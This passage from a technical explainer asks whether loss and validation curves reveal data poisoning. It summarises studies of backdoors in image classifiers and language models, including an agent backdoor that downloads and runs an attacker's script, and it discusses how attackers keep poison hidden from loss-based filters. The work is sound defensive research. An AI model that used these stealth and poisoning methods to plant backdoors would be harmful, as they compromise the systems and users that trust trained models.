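A validation score can also collapse when the weights are fine. Many image classifiers use batch normalization, which subtracts the mean $\mu$ from the values inside the network and divides them by their standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\hat a = \frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}$$

During training, batch normalization uses the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the current batch. During evaluation, it uses running averages stored during training. If these averages no longer match the weights, the network receives incorrectly normalized values. For example, if the values now have a mean of 5 but the stored mean is 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, the normalized values average 3 instead of 0. The validation loss can then jump while the training loss stays the same, because training doesn't use the stored averages.

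Pan had this problem when evaluating the averaged weights. With their stored statistics, these models did no better than guessing. After Pan recalculated the statistics on 4,096 training images, without changing the weights, they were the robust models described above. The same mismatch could occur during an ordinary run if the weights changed faster than the stored averages. The mismatch can't explain the falls in K2-Horizon, whose models use a type of normalization that stores no running statistics.

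### Checking a fall before blaming the data

Engineers can rule out several of these causes without retraining anything. They can evaluate the same checkpoint again, try a second validation set and read what the model produced. The likely results are:

| Cause | Same checkpoint again | Second validation set | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary evaluation fault | Score recovers | Normal score | Missing or cut-off answers the first time |
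| Unlucky choice of questions | Same low score | Normal score | Ordinary mistakes |
| Changed answer format | Same low score | Low if it needs the same format | Right answers in an unexpected form |
| Stale batch-normalization statistics | Same low score | Low score | Wrong, but normal after recalculation |
| Real loss of ability | Same low score | Low if it tests the same ability | Wrong answers |

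For a language model, measuring the loss on correct written solutions also helps. The model doesn't have to generate an answer, so a change in how it formats answers should have little effect on this loss. If the loss is unchanged but the score has fallen by 15 points, the first thing to check is the grading.

The second validation set has to test the right ability. On unaltered images, Pan's collapsing model improved from 73% to 80% while its accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%. Accuracy under a weak attack with three small steps was just as misleading, rising to 86%. In another of Pan's runs, even the usual ten-step validation score stayed high although the model had lost its robustness on the test images.

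If the model has really lost ability, the cause may be bad data, but it may also be the training method, as in catastrophic overfitting. Rerunning the part of training just before the fall with the same data and a different method can help to tell which, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion did for whole runs.

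## Poisoning that left the curves unchanged: MetaPoison and language-model backdoors

Catastrophic overfitting ruins a validation score even when the data is clean. Poisoning can change how a model behaves on the inputs an attacker targets while the training and validation curves look normal. The most direct test of this used image classifiers small enough to train hundreds of times.

### Three groups of 72 models

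*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack meant to make a classifier mislabel one chosen photograph. For example, the attacker might want a particular picture of a bird to be classified as a dog. They alter some of the dog pictures in the training set, too slightly for a person to notice. Every altered picture still shows a dog and has the label "dog", so someone checking the labels would find nothing wrong.

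The alterations have to work after the victim has trained on them, which puts one optimization problem inside another:

$$\min_{X_p} \; L_{\text{adv}}\big(x_t, y_{\text{adv}};\, \theta^*(X_p)\big), \qquad \theta^*(X_p) = \arg\min_\theta \; L_{\text{train}}(X_c \cup X_p;\, \theta)$$

Here $X_p$ are the altered pictures, $X_c$ the untouched ones, $x_t$ the target picture and $y_{\text{adv}}$ the label the attacker wants. The weights $\theta^*$ are the ones the victim gets from ordinary training. Solving this problem exactly would mean retraining a network after every small change to a pixel.

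MetaPoison calculates the effect of altered pictures over only two training steps. The attacker trains 24 models of their own, each at a different stage of training. For each one, the software takes two steps on data that include the altered pictures, measures how close the model has come to classifying the bird as a dog, and calculates how to change the pixels to bring it closer. It repeats this 60 times while the models continue training, and restarts them from new random weights when they finish. The attacker needs this variety because they don't know the victim's initial weights or data order, and alterations tuned to a single model didn't work on others.

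To see whether the poison showed up during training, Huang and colleagues trained 216 copies of a small network on CIFAR-10. They used clean data for 72, altered 0.5% of the pictures for another 72, and altered 5% for the rest. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 dogs among its 50,000 training pictures, so altering 5% meant altering half the dogs. The target was the same bird throughout, and the models within each group differed only in their random seed.

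They followed the attack with a separate measure, the adversarial loss on the target picture:

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \max_{c \neq \text{dog}} z_c - z_{\text{dog}}$$

where $z_c$ is the model's score for class $c$. The adversarial loss is above zero when some other label wins and below zero when the model calls the bird a dog.

| Share of pictures altered | Pictures altered | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Adversarial loss on the target bird |
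|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% after about 50 epochs | About 80% | About 12 |
| 0.5% | 250 | Same | Same | Around 0 |
| 5% | 2,500 | Same | Same | About −6 |

The training curves of the three groups of models rose at the same rate, and their validation curves were indistinguishable too. Only the adversarial loss differed, starting at about the same level in every model and then splitting into three bands. The attack worked in only some of the models trained with 0.5% of the pictures altered.

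Huang and colleagues conclude that nobody could detect the poisoning from the training or validation curves. The evidence is strong for the curves they plotted, but these show accuracy, not loss. A model can become slightly less confident about many pictures without misclassifying more of them, so they could have missed a small difference in loss. They also compared the curves by eye. Averaging 72 runs might reveal a tiny difference between the groups, but a defender normally has one run and no clean group to compare it with.

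The curves look alike because many different settings of the weights fit the training pictures equally well. The altered pictures steer training towards a setting that also mislabels the bird. The victim's software minimizes only the training loss, but the adversarial loss falls with it.

### The curve a defender cannot plot

To plot the adversarial loss, a defender would need to know which picture the attacker chose and which wrong label they want. The picture isn't in the training set, and it may be a photograph only the attacker has.

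Even if the target picture is among 10,000 validation pictures, misclassifying it lowers validation accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, while the standard error of a score of 80% is 0.4 points. Plotting a separate curve for every validation picture would not help much either, because a model with 80% accuracy misclassifies about 2,000 of them anyway, and Huang and colleagues found that the loss on a single picture fluctuates a lot between steps and between runs.

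With a backdoor, the defender has to guess the trigger instead. If the trigger is three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities.

### Gibberish on command

Language models cost far more to train, so nobody has repeated the 216-model test on them at a realistic size. Researchers have instead trained fewer poisoned models and checked whether they behave normally without the trigger.

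Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They tested four attacks, each poisoning 0.1% of the training data. Three used a trigger meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its prompt (which may be confidential) or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and taught the model false facts or a preference for certain products. They then trained the models on clean conversations, as developers do to turn a language model into a chatbot.

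Every attack except the one aimed at harmful requests survived this clean training. The gibberish attack was the most effective, spoiling up to 100% of responses to prompts containing the trigger. It still had a clear effect when the researchers cut the poison to 0.001% of tokens.

Without the trigger, the models with the gibberish backdoor produced no more gibberish than clean models. Zhang, Rando and colleagues also report no significant differences in benchmark scores, but their table lists only the unpoisoned models, so readers can't check this. They don't show a training-loss curve for any of the attacks.

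### 250 documents in 260 billion tokens

An attacker is unlikely to keep control of a fixed percentage of a dataset as developers enlarge it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) therefore kept the number of poisoned documents constant as the dataset grew. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, half of them on about 20 tokens per parameter and the rest on about 10 or 40. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger, then a long run of random tokens.

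The measure of success was how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's text. An increase of 50 meant a noticeable deterioration. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

The 13-billion-parameter model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter model, but the same 250 documents were enough to backdoor both. The documents made up 0.0035% of the smaller model's tokens and 0.00016% of the larger one's.

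Souly and colleagues plot the effect of the trigger throughout training, but they don't report the training loss. The trigger's effect is the language-model counterpart of MetaPoison's adversarial loss, and a defender would need to know the trigger to plot it.

They do report benchmark scores from a second experiment, in which they resumed training Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters. The backdoor made it switch from English to German after the trigger. After five fully poisoned batches and 995 clean batches, the model scored within one percentage point of the clean model on all eight benchmarks, and within 0.6 points on seven of them.

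Those five batches might well have shown up in the training loss. In each sequence, a German translation replaced 300 of the 2,048 tokens. If the loss on those 300 tokens were just one nat higher per token, the loss on the whole batch would rise by about 0.15 nats, which would be easy to see on many curves. But an attacker who plants documents on the web can't normally choose which batch the documents end up in.

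### How little the average moves

If a share $f$ of the tokens is poisoned and each poisoned token costs $\delta$ nats more than an ordinary one, the average loss rises by

$$\Delta L = f\,\delta$$

The poisoned documents in the first experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, and with an assumed extra cost of 5 nats per token, the average loss rises by

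$$\frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \times 5 \approx 0.000008 \text{ nats}$$

The result doesn't depend much on the extra loss assumed for each poisoned token. Even if each one added 10 nats, roughly as much as random tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000 would add, the average loss would rise by only 0.000016 nats.

An engineer sees the loss of each batch, where a single document counts for more. Pythia's batches hold 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. One poisoned document in such a batch raises its loss by

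$$\frac{1{,}680}{2{,}097{,}152} \times 5 \approx 0.004 \text{ nats}$$

| Where the poison is | Share of tokens | Rise in the average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 250 documents in the 13-billion-parameter model's data | 0.00016% | 0.000008 nats |
| 250 documents in the 600-million-parameter model's data | 0.0035% | 0.00018 nats |
| One document in one Pythia-sized batch | 0.08% | 0.004 nats |
| Any dataset with 0.1% poison | 0.1% | 0.005 nats |

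In the worked example of the K2 team's spike detector, the loss typically fluctuated by about 0.015 nats between batches, and the detector flagged a rise of five times that. Setting it off would take about 19 poisoned documents in the same batch. With batches of this size, training the largest model would take about 124,000 steps, so the 250 documents would probably all fall in different batches.

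The poison does leave a statistical trace. The average loss of the 250 batches that contained a poisoned document would stand out by about four standard errors. But a defender could calculate that average only if they already knew which batches were poisoned.

When poison makes up a constant 0.1% of the data, as in the 2024 experiments, nearly every batch contains some. The poison then raises the whole curve slightly without causing a spike, as the steady noise did in the earlier experiments.

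All of this covers only the direct effect of the poisoned tokens on the average loss. Poison could also damage the weights and so raise the loss on ordinary text. The noise experiments found such damage, but they corrupted at least 5% of the training data, about 30,000 times the share that was poisoned for the largest model here.

### A clean model that scored worse than the poisoned one

Dilution is much weaker in fine-tuning, where batches are small. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 32 examples per batch. The backdoor made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. If the loss on one of the 32 examples is 5 nats per token higher than usual, the batch loss rises by about 0.16 nats. But a harmful answer in fluent English should raise the loss much less than gibberish would, and small batches also make the curve noisier.

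They checked one of these models on several benchmarks. It had trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, and they compared it with a model fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples:

| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | After clean fine-tuning | After poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC-Challenge | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA | 76% | 58% | 69% |

Fine-tuning lowered all the scores, but it lowered the clean model's more, so an engineer who took a larger drop as a sign of poisoning would have suspected the wrong model. Souly and colleagues attribute part of the drop to answer format, because the fine-tuning examples contained no multiple-choice questions and the models had trouble answering with a single letter. The poisoned data may have lowered the scores less because they were more varied. Each score comes from only 100 questions, so the smaller differences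 could be due to chance.

### Experiments from 2026

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous behaviour than producing gibberish. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands. The backdoor made the agent download a script from the attacker's website and run it. In the most successful version, the trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on Anthropic's computers.

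The most effective poison consisted of ordinary-looking technical documents, such as a note on a software change, which mentioned in passing that a certain kind of path calls for a certain command. The documents didn't show the attack taking place. Another language model had written them in fluent prose, which may be easier to predict than the average web page. If so, the poison would slightly lower the training loss.

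The 4-billion-parameter agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. This is a generous way to count, since a success rate of about 8% per attempt would produce that figure if every prompt were equally vulnerable. But an attacker may need only one success. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

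The developers had no obvious moment to catch the backdoor, either during pre-training or during the later training on clean data. Right after pre-training, the trigger had little effect because the model hadn't yet learned the format of the agent's conversations. The backdoor appeared only when the developers taught the model that format with clean data. Even a defender who knew the trigger and tested it throughout pre-training could have concluded that the model was safe.

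Hu and colleagues measured normal behaviour with benchmarks. After pre-training, the 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% with poisoned data and 58.3% without it. The researchers conclude that testing a model's abilities on clean inputs does not reveal the backdoor.

Some of their attacks still had an effect when only 0.0005% of the tokens, about 500,000, were poisoned. The gibberish attack of 2024 worked with about a million, and the 250 documents of 2025 contained 420,000. The attacks and the measures of success differ too much for a precise comparison, but an attack can evidently work with too little text to shift an average over hundreds of billions of tokens.

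*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) comes closer to measuring the validation curve. It pairs each poisoned language model with a clean one that has the same design, amount of text and training schedule, then compares their perplexities on clean text. The poison is either gibberish or a switch of language. If the ratio of poisoned to clean perplexity were 1.01, the poisoned model's loss would be about 0.01 nats higher. A developer with a single run couldn't calculate this ratio. The effect of the poison depended on model size and on how far training had progressed.

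Another attack hides its effect in the loss on one private piece of text. In an example from *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026), poisoned training examples raised the probability that a model gave to a chosen secret from 0.003 to 0.44, which lowered the total loss on the secret from about 5.8 nats to 0.8. They did this by raising the loss on similar texts, so that the secret became the most likely continuation and an attacker could extract it. The attack had no measurable effect on the model's general abilities.

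### Stealth against strength

*Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) describes a trade-off between making an attack undetectable, so that a defender can't tell whether the model has trained on poison, and making it robust, so that it survives attempts to repair the model. Adding more poisoned examples makes the backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect.

To show this, they built two defences for image classifiers that need only a small set of trusted pictures. The repair method retrains the model so that its internal representations differ as much as possible from the original's, while its accuracy on the trusted pictures stays high. This tends to break the link between the trigger and the attacker's label. The detection method searches for patterns that push the suspect model's predictions towards one class, then checks whether that model is more sensitive to them than a repaired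 copy is. Both models share the ordinary weaknesses of image classifiers, so a large difference in sensitivity suggests a planted trigger.

With 500 trusted pictures, equal to 1% of CIFAR-10's training set, the repair method removed every backdoor tested and lowered accuracy by at most 2%. For ImageNet, a much larger collection, it needed trusted pictures equal to 2.5% of the training set. All the attacks in these tests used a trigger, so the results don't show that the defences would stop an attack like MetaPoison, which doesn't use one.

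The trade-off constrains an attacker only if the defender uses a test that responds to the poison, and average curves respond very little. In the 13-billion-parameter run, raising the average loss by just 0.01 nats would take about 310,000 of the poisoned documents, over 1,200 times the number that planted the backdoor. With MetaPoison, altering 1% of the training pictures was enough for a 72% success rate on the same type of network. The attack noticeably affected validation accuracy only at 10%, when Huang and colleagues had altered as many pictures as a whole class contains. If the defender watches only averages, an attacker can therefore use much more poison than the attack needs, which should also make the damage harder to repair.

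Backdoors planted with small doses of poison seem fragile in language models. When Souly and colleagues continued training the poisoned Pythia model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. Fine-tuning the model to answer German questions in English reduced the attack's success almost to zero. They didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor in their 13-billion-parameter model would survive the training that turns a model into a chatbot, so a backdoor planted with 250 documents may not last.

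An attacker who spreads the poison out does not need more of it. In the Pythia experiments, batches with a high concentration of poison needed more poisoned sequences in total to produce the same effect. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. If so, scattering the poison at random, which hides it on a loss curve, would also be the most efficient way to use it.

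Some attackers can set the balance explicitly. Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, attack world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions so that the agent can plan. The attacker looks for a harmful world model by minimizing

$$J + \lambda L$$

where $J$ is the agent's total reward in the real environment and $L$ is the world model's prediction error. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to keeping the predictions accurate and less to doing damage. The attacker then alters a small share of the recorded outcomes used to update the model, keeping each altered outcome about as far from the model's prediction as real outcomes usually are.

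The altered records got past checks for unusually large errors and for small errors that add up over time. A training method that ignores the worst-fitting examples didn't stop the attack either. A prepared defender might do better, because these defences were not designed for this attack and the attacker in the main experiments knew the victim's model in detail. The attack also substantially reduced the agents' performance, which an attack with a hidden trigger would avoid. A developer watching only the prediction error could miss this drop, but would have a good chance of seeing it by running the updated agent on its usual tasks.

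## Poisoning that showed in the losses

An attacker who wants a classifier to fail on ordinary inputs has to raise its loss on those inputs, so this kind of poisoning is much easier to see than a backdoor. Some backdoors also change the losses of individual training examples, although the average loss hides this. Researchers have built detectors based on each of these effects, and several worked well against the attacks they were designed for.

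### An alarm for a network that keeps learning

OWASP's advice to monitor the loss has a precedent in *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2017). The paper considers a network that keeps learning from new inputs after its main training, as a speech recognizer on a phone might. The attacker knows the network's weights and slips in examples with false labels. For instance, the attacker labels a handwritten 5 as a 6, measures how much training on it raises the loss on normal digits, and changes the pixels to raise that loss further.

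The researchers tested the attack on a small network that recognized 96.8% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard dataset. The most effective version of the attack reduced the network's accuracy to below 10%, about the level of guessing.

Their alarm has two stages. The software calculates the loss on each new example and records a warning if the loss exceeds a threshold. Once the number of warnings passes a second threshold, the software measures accuracy on a validation set. If the accuracy is abnormal, it raises an alarm. Otherwise, it resets the count to zero. This adds very little computation, because training calculates the loss anyway and the slower validation check runs only occasionally.

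On MNIST, the lowest loss from a poisoned input was clearly above the highest loss from a normal one. The gap remained even when the poisoned inputs were random pixels. Yang and colleagues describe the alarm as preliminary and give no detection or false-alarm rates.

The gap can't hold for every normal digit. The network misclassified about 3% of them, and for each of those it must have given the correct label a probability below one half, which means a loss above 0.69 nats. The researchers showed the gap only for MNIST. They also attacked a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, but it was only 71.2% accurate before the attack, so more than a quarter of normal photographs would have a loss above 0.69 and the gap might disappear.

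The second stage makes false warnings tolerable. If 3% of normal digits set off a warning and the software runs a check after 100 warnings, it will run an unnecessary check about every 3,300 digits. But the second stage also limits the alarm to poison that lowers validation accuracy. Even if the mislabelled pictures used to plant a backdoor set off warnings, validation accuracy would still look normal, so the software would clear the warnings and continue training. Correctly labelled poison, such as the dog pictures in MetaPoison, might not set off any first-stage warnings.

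The alarm also works only if the network already performs well. At the start of training, every example has a high loss, so a false label doesn't stand out.

### Unlearnable examples

Poison can also ruin accuracy while making the training loss fall. People who publish photographs may not want companies to train on them, so researchers have developed ways to make "unlearnable examples", which are pictures altered almost invisibly so that they are useless for training. These methods leave the labels correct and usually alter every picture in the dataset.

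The original method looks like adversarial training with one word changed:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{(x,y)} \; \min_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} \; L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)$$

The inner maximum has become a minimum, so the added noise $\delta$ lowers the loss as much as possible. The noise makes each label easy to predict, so a network that later trains on the pictures can learn the noise instead of their content.

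Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, recorded learning curves for many types of noise. On poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures, training accuracy quickly reached 100% at learning rates of 0.01 and 0.001. Accuracy on clean test pictures either never rose or rose slightly and soon fell back. These are results for ResNet-18, a common image classifier:

| Noise added to the training pictures | Final test accuracy | Highest test accuracy |
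|---|---|---|
| One random pattern per class | 11.0% | 79.3% |
| Loss-minimizing, one pattern per class | 10.0% | 49.0% |
| Loss-minimizing, one pattern per picture | 10.1% | 40.8% |
| Autoregressive (each pixel's change follows from its neighbours') | 17.2% | 65.7% |

The table exaggerates how far accuracy fell within a single run. The final accuracy comes from training at a learning rate of 0.1, while the highest is the best reached at any point with any of four learning rates from 0.1 to 0.0001. The highest values still show that the networks briefly learned something about the pictures themselves.

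The clearest sign appeared at the lowest learning rate, 0.0001, where training on clean pictures did not converge but training on poisoned ones still reached 100% accuracy. If a network reaches high accuracy on a difficult dataset at a learning rate that is normally too low, an engineer should question what it has learned.

A wide gap between training and test accuracy is a less specific sign of poisoning, because overfitting also produces one. In the MetaPoison experiments, the gap was about 20 points even on clean data. With unlearnable examples, it can be about 90 points.

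A developer may never see the gap. If they received the whole dataset from one source and set part of it aside for validation, the validation pictures contain the same noise. In one test, a network scored 99.99% on held-out poisoned pictures and 10.02% on clean ones. To see the problem, the developer needs test pictures from another source.

The pattern also varies between networks. With autoregressive noise, another classifier, DenseNet-121, ended at 82.5% test accuracy, almost exactly its highest value. The curves in *When Priors Backfire* (2026) show that networks that started from random weights had low test accuracy throughout, with no marked peak. The paper is mainly about how unlearnable examples are less effective against pre-trained models, so developers who start from pre-trained weights may see a smaller gap.

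*How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) warns against inferring the cause of these effects from rises and falls in accuracy. This seems right, since catastrophic overfitting can make a score peak and collapse even when no data has been altered.

### Testing how easily a dataset can be learned

Zhu, Yu and Gao use fast learning as a test that developers can run before the main training. They train a very simple model on the suspect dataset and flag the dataset if training accuracy exceeds 70%. A linear classifier, which only adds up weighted pixel values, can fit about 47% of clean CIFAR-10. When the researchers added a different random pattern to the pictures in each class, a linear classifier built from those patterns labelled 49,963 of the 50,000 pictures correctly.

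This test needs no clean validation set, but it depends on the type of noise. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* that a linear classifier fits autoregressive noise and one other type about as poorly as clean data. Zhu, Yu and Gao report that a two-layer network can still detect all the main types they tried. Image augmentation, which randomly crops and recolours pictures during training, can defeat the test. Under strong augmentation, the two-layer network's training accuracy was 27.4% on clean CIFAR-10 and 35.2% on one poisoned version, both far below the threshold. The same augmentation makes the noise harder to learn, so the researchers use it in their defence.

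The 2026 results also suggest that easy patterns are only part of the explanation. Linear classifiers trained on unlearnable examples still labelled over 30% of clean test pictures correctly, whereas deep networks could fall to 10%. Zhu, Miao and colleagues therefore estimated the mutual information between the features a network computes from clean pictures and those it computes from the altered versions, which is how much can be learned about one set from the other. The types of noise that reduced it more also tended to reduce test accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.78 across the methods. Mutual information is hard to estimate in high dimensions, but three other estimators showed a similar trend.

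Real datasets are more likely to mix altered and clean pictures. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) tested this on CIFAR-10:

| Training pictures | Accuracy on clean test pictures |
|---|---|
| All clean | 95.12% |
| Clean half only | 91.16% |
| Clean half and unlearnable half | 69.68% |
| All unlearnable | 28.12% |

Adding the unlearnable half lowered accuracy by 21 points. A developer who has a trustworthy test set and can train with and without each source could easily find this kind of poison, and could show that the source is harmful without explaining the shape of a curve.

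### Backdoored pictures with unusually low losses

Backdoors can also be easy to learn. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine different attacks and plotted the average loss separately for clean and backdoored pictures. The loss on the backdoored pictures fell much faster in all nine cases, and for six attacks it was almost zero after two epochs. A network needs many examples to learn what a bird looks like, but a small checkerboard that always appears with the same label is a much simpler pattern.

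The researchers could separate the two curves because they had planted the poison themselves. A developer would see only the combined curve. If the clean pictures have an average loss of 1.0 and the poisoned tenth of the dataset has a loss near zero, the combined average is about 0.9, which looks like slightly faster learning.

The obvious filter would be to remove the pictures with the lowest losses, but it works poorly. By epoch 20, many clean pictures have low losses too. Li and colleagues therefore changed the loss that the software minimizes during the first 20 epochs:

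$$\operatorname{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\,\ell$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one picture and $\gamma$ is a threshold, normally 0.5. Training lowers the loss as usual until it falls below the threshold, where the sign reverses and training raises it again. The loss on clean pictures tends to stay near 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 61% for the correct label. The loss on backdoored pictures still drops below the threshold because the network learns them quickly.

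The software then selects the 1% of pictures with the lowest losses. It trains normally for another 60 epochs to recover accuracy. In the last 20 epochs, it raises the loss on the selected pictures and lowers it on the rest, which breaks the link between the trigger and the attacker's label.

| Dataset | Backdoored share of the selected 1%, ordinary loss | Same, with the threshold | Attack success without the defence | Attack success with the defence |
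|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 26% | 100% | 97.7% | 7.7% |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 89% | 100% | 99.4% | 7.3% |
| Part of ImageNet | 21% | 100% | 99.6% | 6.0% |

The selection results are for a single simple attack, while the success rates are averages over four to ten attacks. Results varied by attack, and the hardest to stop on CIFAR-10 still succeeded 29.8% of the time after the defence.

The final stage is essential because the software selects only 500 of the 5,000 backdoored pictures. When the researchers deleted those 500 and retrained the network, the attack still succeeded every time.

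The method doesn't show whether a dataset is poisoned, because it selects 1% of the pictures even when none are poisoned. On a clean CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy slightly, from 89.1% to 88.4%.

Small doses are also a problem. Some attacks work with only 50 backdoored pictures, so at least 450 of the 500 selected pictures would be clean. The defence worked well when 1% of the pictures were poisoned, but that was still 500 pictures.

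### Instruction data with unusually high losses

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested nearly the opposite filter on text. Instruction tuning trains a language model on examples of tasks and correct responses. Public collections of these examples accept contributions from strangers, so an attacker can submit some too.

In the main experiment, the attacker wanted models to treat any text mentioning James Bond as positive, so they labelled negative texts that mentioned him as positive. The models trained on about 5,000 examples from ten datasets, and 20 to 400 of those examples were poisoned. With enough poisoned examples, models with 3 and 11 billion parameters misclassified nearly all the negative test texts that mentioned James Bond, even on 13 tasks that were not in the training data. Accuracy on ordinary texts did not change.

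Wan and colleagues chose the most effective texts by considering a simple classifier that counts words. Let $x_T$ be the number of times the trigger appears and $p$ the probability that the classifier gives to "positive". If the label is positive, the gradient for the trigger's weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_T} = -x_T\,(1-p)$$

A text that mentions James Bond once and already looks positive, with a $p$ of 0.9, gives a gradient of size 0.1. One that mentions him three times and looks negative, with a $p$ of 0.2, gives a gradient of size 2.4. The attacker therefore prefers texts whose labels the model assigns a low probability. These texts also have a high loss, 1.61 nats in the second example compared with 0.11 in the first.

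A defender can remove some of the poison by deleting the examples with the highest losses. One version of this filter removed half of the poison by deleting 6.3% of the training data. In a set of 5,000 examples with 100 poisoned, that would mean deleting 315 examples to remove 50 poisoned ones.

The result depended heavily on the model used to measure the losses. With a model that had not yet been instruction-tuned, removing half of the poison meant discarding 22.4% of the data, presumably because many of the legitimate tasks also had high losses. With a model that had trained on the poisoned data for six epochs, it meant discarding 53.2%, which is about what deleting examples at random would have required. By then the model had learned the poison, so the poisoned examples no longer had unusual losses.

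### Two filters that could each keep the other's poison

Li and colleagues look for poisoned examples among those with the lowest losses, while Wan and colleagues look among those with the highest. Both approaches can work because the two groups' models had learned different things before they were trained on the poisoned data.

| | Image classifier with a backdoor | Instruction-tuned language model |
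|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Random | Pre-trained |
| Poisoned examples at the start | About as surprising as the others | Unusually surprising |
| During training | Loss falls unusually fast | Loss falls as the model learns the trigger |
| Where the filter looks | Lowest losses, early in training | Highest losses, before the model has learned the poison |

A ten-class image classifier with random weights gives each label a probability of about one tenth, so true and false labels both have a loss of about 2.3 nats. A pre-trained language model already associates hostile reviews with negative labels, so a positive label on one has a high loss from the start. As the model learns to associate James Bond with a positive label, the losses on the poisoned texts fall from above the normal range to below it. While they are within that range, neither filter would work, and a defender who used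 the wrong one could delete good examples and keep the poisoned ones.

Attackers can also try to keep the losses normal from the start, as Hu, Sun and Zheng did in their attack on world models. Wan and colleagues designed a version of their attack that used correctly labeled texts that were only slightly positive. Deleting all such texts would remove many difficult but legitimate examples.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might get past their filter by keeping the losses high, but in 2021 they did not know how to do so without controlling the training. One conceivable way is to put the trigger on correctly labelled pictures as well. If half the pictures with the trigger carry the attacker's label, the trigger alone can't bring their average loss below 0.69 nats, which is above the threshold. Mixing the labels this way would also make the backdoor much less reliable, because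 the trigger would predict the attacker's label only half the time. This fits the researchers' argument that stronger backdoors are easier to detect, but an attacker may be satisfied with a weak one.

### Voting on updates in federated learning

In federated learning, many devices or organizations train one model without sharing their data. A server sends the current model to a few participants, called clients. Each trains it on private data and returns the changes, and the server averages them. In the simplest version, if $G$ is the current model and $M_i$ is the model from client $i$, the next model is

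$$G' = G + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(M_i - G)$$

With ten clients, an honest update counts for a tenth of the result. But a dishonest client can multiply its change by ten and replace most of the shared model with its own, including a backdoor. Many systems also encrypt individual updates to protect privacy, so the server can inspect only their total.

Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020) proposed in *BaFFLe* that clients check the combined model. After each round, ten randomly chosen clients test it on their own data and vote on whether to keep it. In the usual setting, the server discards the update and returns to the previous model if at least five clients vote against it.

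Each client compares the new model with the last accepted one by measuring, for each class, how much the error has changed among pictures that belong to the class and among pictures wrongly assigned to it. For CIFAR-10, this gives 20 numbers per update. The client then uses a standard outlier-detection method to compare these with the numbers from recent accepted updates. If the new update is more of an outlier than recent ones usually were, the client votes to reject it.

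Measuring the error for each class separately makes a narrow change easier to see. Suppose a client has 450 pictures, 45 of them cars, and the new model misclassifies nine more cars than the old one did. Overall accuracy falls by only two percentage points, but the error on cars rises by 20 points.

In the CIFAR-10 tests, the attacker wanted the model to classify cars in front of a striped background as birds. None of the clients who voted had such pictures, so they could detect the attack only through its side effects on normal pictures. The other dataset, FEMNIST, contains handwritten characters. There the attacker relabelled a whole class, which is much less subtle. These are the results when the server also voted:

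| Recent updates used for comparison | CIFAR-10 false alarms | CIFAR-10 attacks missed | FEMNIST false alarms | FEMNIST attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1–3.6% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 2.9–4.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 0–3.2% | 0–20% | 0% | 0–10% |

Using 20 recent updates, BaFFLe caught every attack and rejected fewer than 5% of honest updates. Using 10, it missed every attack on FEMNIST, even though the attack affected a whole class. It also raised no false alarms with 10, so that setting would have looked excellent in a test without poisoned updates.

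The clients' votes helped because a single small validation set is noisy, and combining votes evens out some of the noise. When the server checked the updates without them, using 20 updates for comparison, it rejected 11% to 19% of honest updates on CIFAR-10.

If an attack occurs once in 1,000 rounds, a false-alarm rate of 3% means about 30 false alarms for each real attack. But a false alarm wastes only one round of training, so the server can reasonably act on fairly weak evidence.

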